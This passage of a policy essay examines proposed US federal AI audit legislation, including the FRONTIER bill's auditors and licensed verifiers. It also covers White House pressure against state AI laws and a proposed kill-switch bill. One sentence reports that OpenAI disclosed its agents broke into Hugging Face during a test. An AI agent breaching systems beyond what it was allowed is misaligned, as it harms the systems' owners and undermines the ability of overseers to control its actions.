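| Who checks? | An outside auditor checks large developers' compliance every year; a licensed verification organisation also judges whether very large developers' precautions are adequate |
| Who chooses and pays the checker? | The developer chooses and may pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the result; verification organisations need a government licence |
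| Who sees the findings? | The public gets a summary and a redacted report; the government gets the verification organisation's report at the same time as the developer |
| What follows from failure? | Up to $1 million per violation per day; in an emergency, the commerce secretary can suspend a model |

The most important feature of the bill is the difference between its two checks. The yearly auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, as in Anthropic's procedural review. The verification organisation, which must report at least every six months, judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. No voluntary arrangement gives an outsider both that task and a route to a legal sanction. If the organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary, who can suspend the model's development, release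 or internal use. The penalty for violating such an order is up to $10 million per violation per day (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026).

Several provisions address familiar weaknesses in auditing. A verification organisation can lose its licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. It therefore has a reason to report problems, unlike the auditors in Gujarat under the old system. The Commerce Department can also order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings. The government receives the finished report at the same time as the developer, so the developer can't negotiate its wording before anyone else reads it.

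Developers would still choose among the licensed organisations and could look for a lenient one. The bill also shields these organisations from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, which removes one reason to be careful. They apply a loose standard, under which safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Two honest assessors could easily disagree about whether a model's benefits to medicine outweigh a small chance of such an incident.

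*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a Politico report that OpenAI backs the bill, and describes the bill as making companies embed outside evaluators. The bill's text differs slightly. It requires continuing assessment and timely access to staff, records and systems, but doesn't require companies to let evaluators work on site.

OpenAI supported the bill in September, when it would still have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Continued support after that change would be better evidence that a company wants the audits for their own sake.

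### The White House and state law

The Trump administration prefers that companies police themselves, as in the accord, and it has spent a year trying to stop states from doing more. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main moves. In December 2025 an executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal regulation overrides state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no power to override state law.

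None of these is a statute. Congress had its clearest chance to override state AI laws in July 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. As of early December 2026, no federal law overrides SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315.

The pressure has had effects anyway. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. In February the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In May Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law based on notices, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice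 Department. Other opponents of both measures may have had more influence than Washington. Still, in the invented example, changes like these would move a developer from the 40% row to the 10% row.

Opponents of state laws have a serious argument about the burden of compliance. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 passed. A developer that must satisfy many slightly different audit rules may assign its scarce safety staff to paperwork. The group's estimate that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 is much less persuasive, because it depends on the group's own assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI.

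Obernolte and Trahan's first attempt, a June 2026 discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, offered compulsory transparency and outside audits in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* describes the pairing, and the short freeze, as an attempt to make the trade politically workable. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that the head of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation both opposed any limit on states. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the conservative Republican Chip Roy called pre-emption a "non-starter". The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills, and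 the safety rules became the FRONTIER bill.

### Where the federal bills stood in December 2026

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a combined bill ready for a vote in December. Instead, the Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and Trahan began rewriting the bill. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors. She has released a summary but not the full text.

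A second bill, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. They introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill and reports that Lieu is also drafting one on testing, auditing and disclosure.

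Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The Democrats will hold at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes. A binding audit law will therefore need Republican votes, and many more of them if Trump opposes it. At a panel on 1 December, a state legislator, an industry lobbyist and a privacy advocate all doubted that comprehensive federal legislation would come soon (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The threat of federal law has probably grown since the election, but a developer could still reasonably put the chance of one passing in 2027 well below 50%.

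### Law first or practice first?

People who want law to come first point out that voluntary schemes miss the companies that decline to join. Six of the twenty Seoul signatories had published no framework ten months after their deadline, and nothing happened to them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty to fix what the testers find. Evidence from other industries supports her. Honest audits in Gujarat reduced pollution mainly at plants that had reason to fear closure, and a regulator backed the American nuclear industry's inspectors.

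The argument for developing practice before law is that legislators can't require an audit nobody knows how to do. Matt Schruers, who heads the industry association, said on the same panel that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit measures and against which standards. He has an interest in delay, but the Institute for Security and Technology makes much the same point about OpenAI's blueprint. Without several years of voluntary frameworks to borrow from, legislators would have had little to put into SB 53 or the FRONTIER bill. SB 53 requires the kind of document that Anthropic first published in 2023, and the FRONTIER bill directs developers to draw on widely accepted industry practices.

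The evidence is less clear for the pessimistic half of the model, which predicts that voluntary practice prevents law. By the chemical association's own account, legislators had still made most of Responsible Care's requirements compulsory by 2002. In AI, three states have new laws alongside companies' promises. The White House has used the accord as a reason to hold back on binding rules, but it opposed them before the accord existed, so the accord may not have changed its position.

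The evidence favours legislating first for duties that outsiders can already check, such as publishing a framework, telling the truth about following it and reporting incidents. Methods for judging whether a company's safeguards are adequate, however, have to come from people doing that work, nearly all of which is voluntary for now. A law can still set a date for requiring such assessments. The FRONTIER bill would require them starting a year after the government licenses the first organisation able to do them, so a shortage of qualified assessors would postpone the duty indefinitely. Illinois has instead fixed the year as 2028. If there are too few competent auditors by then, the state will have to postpone the audits or accept poor ones, but developers and auditors already know when they need to be ready.
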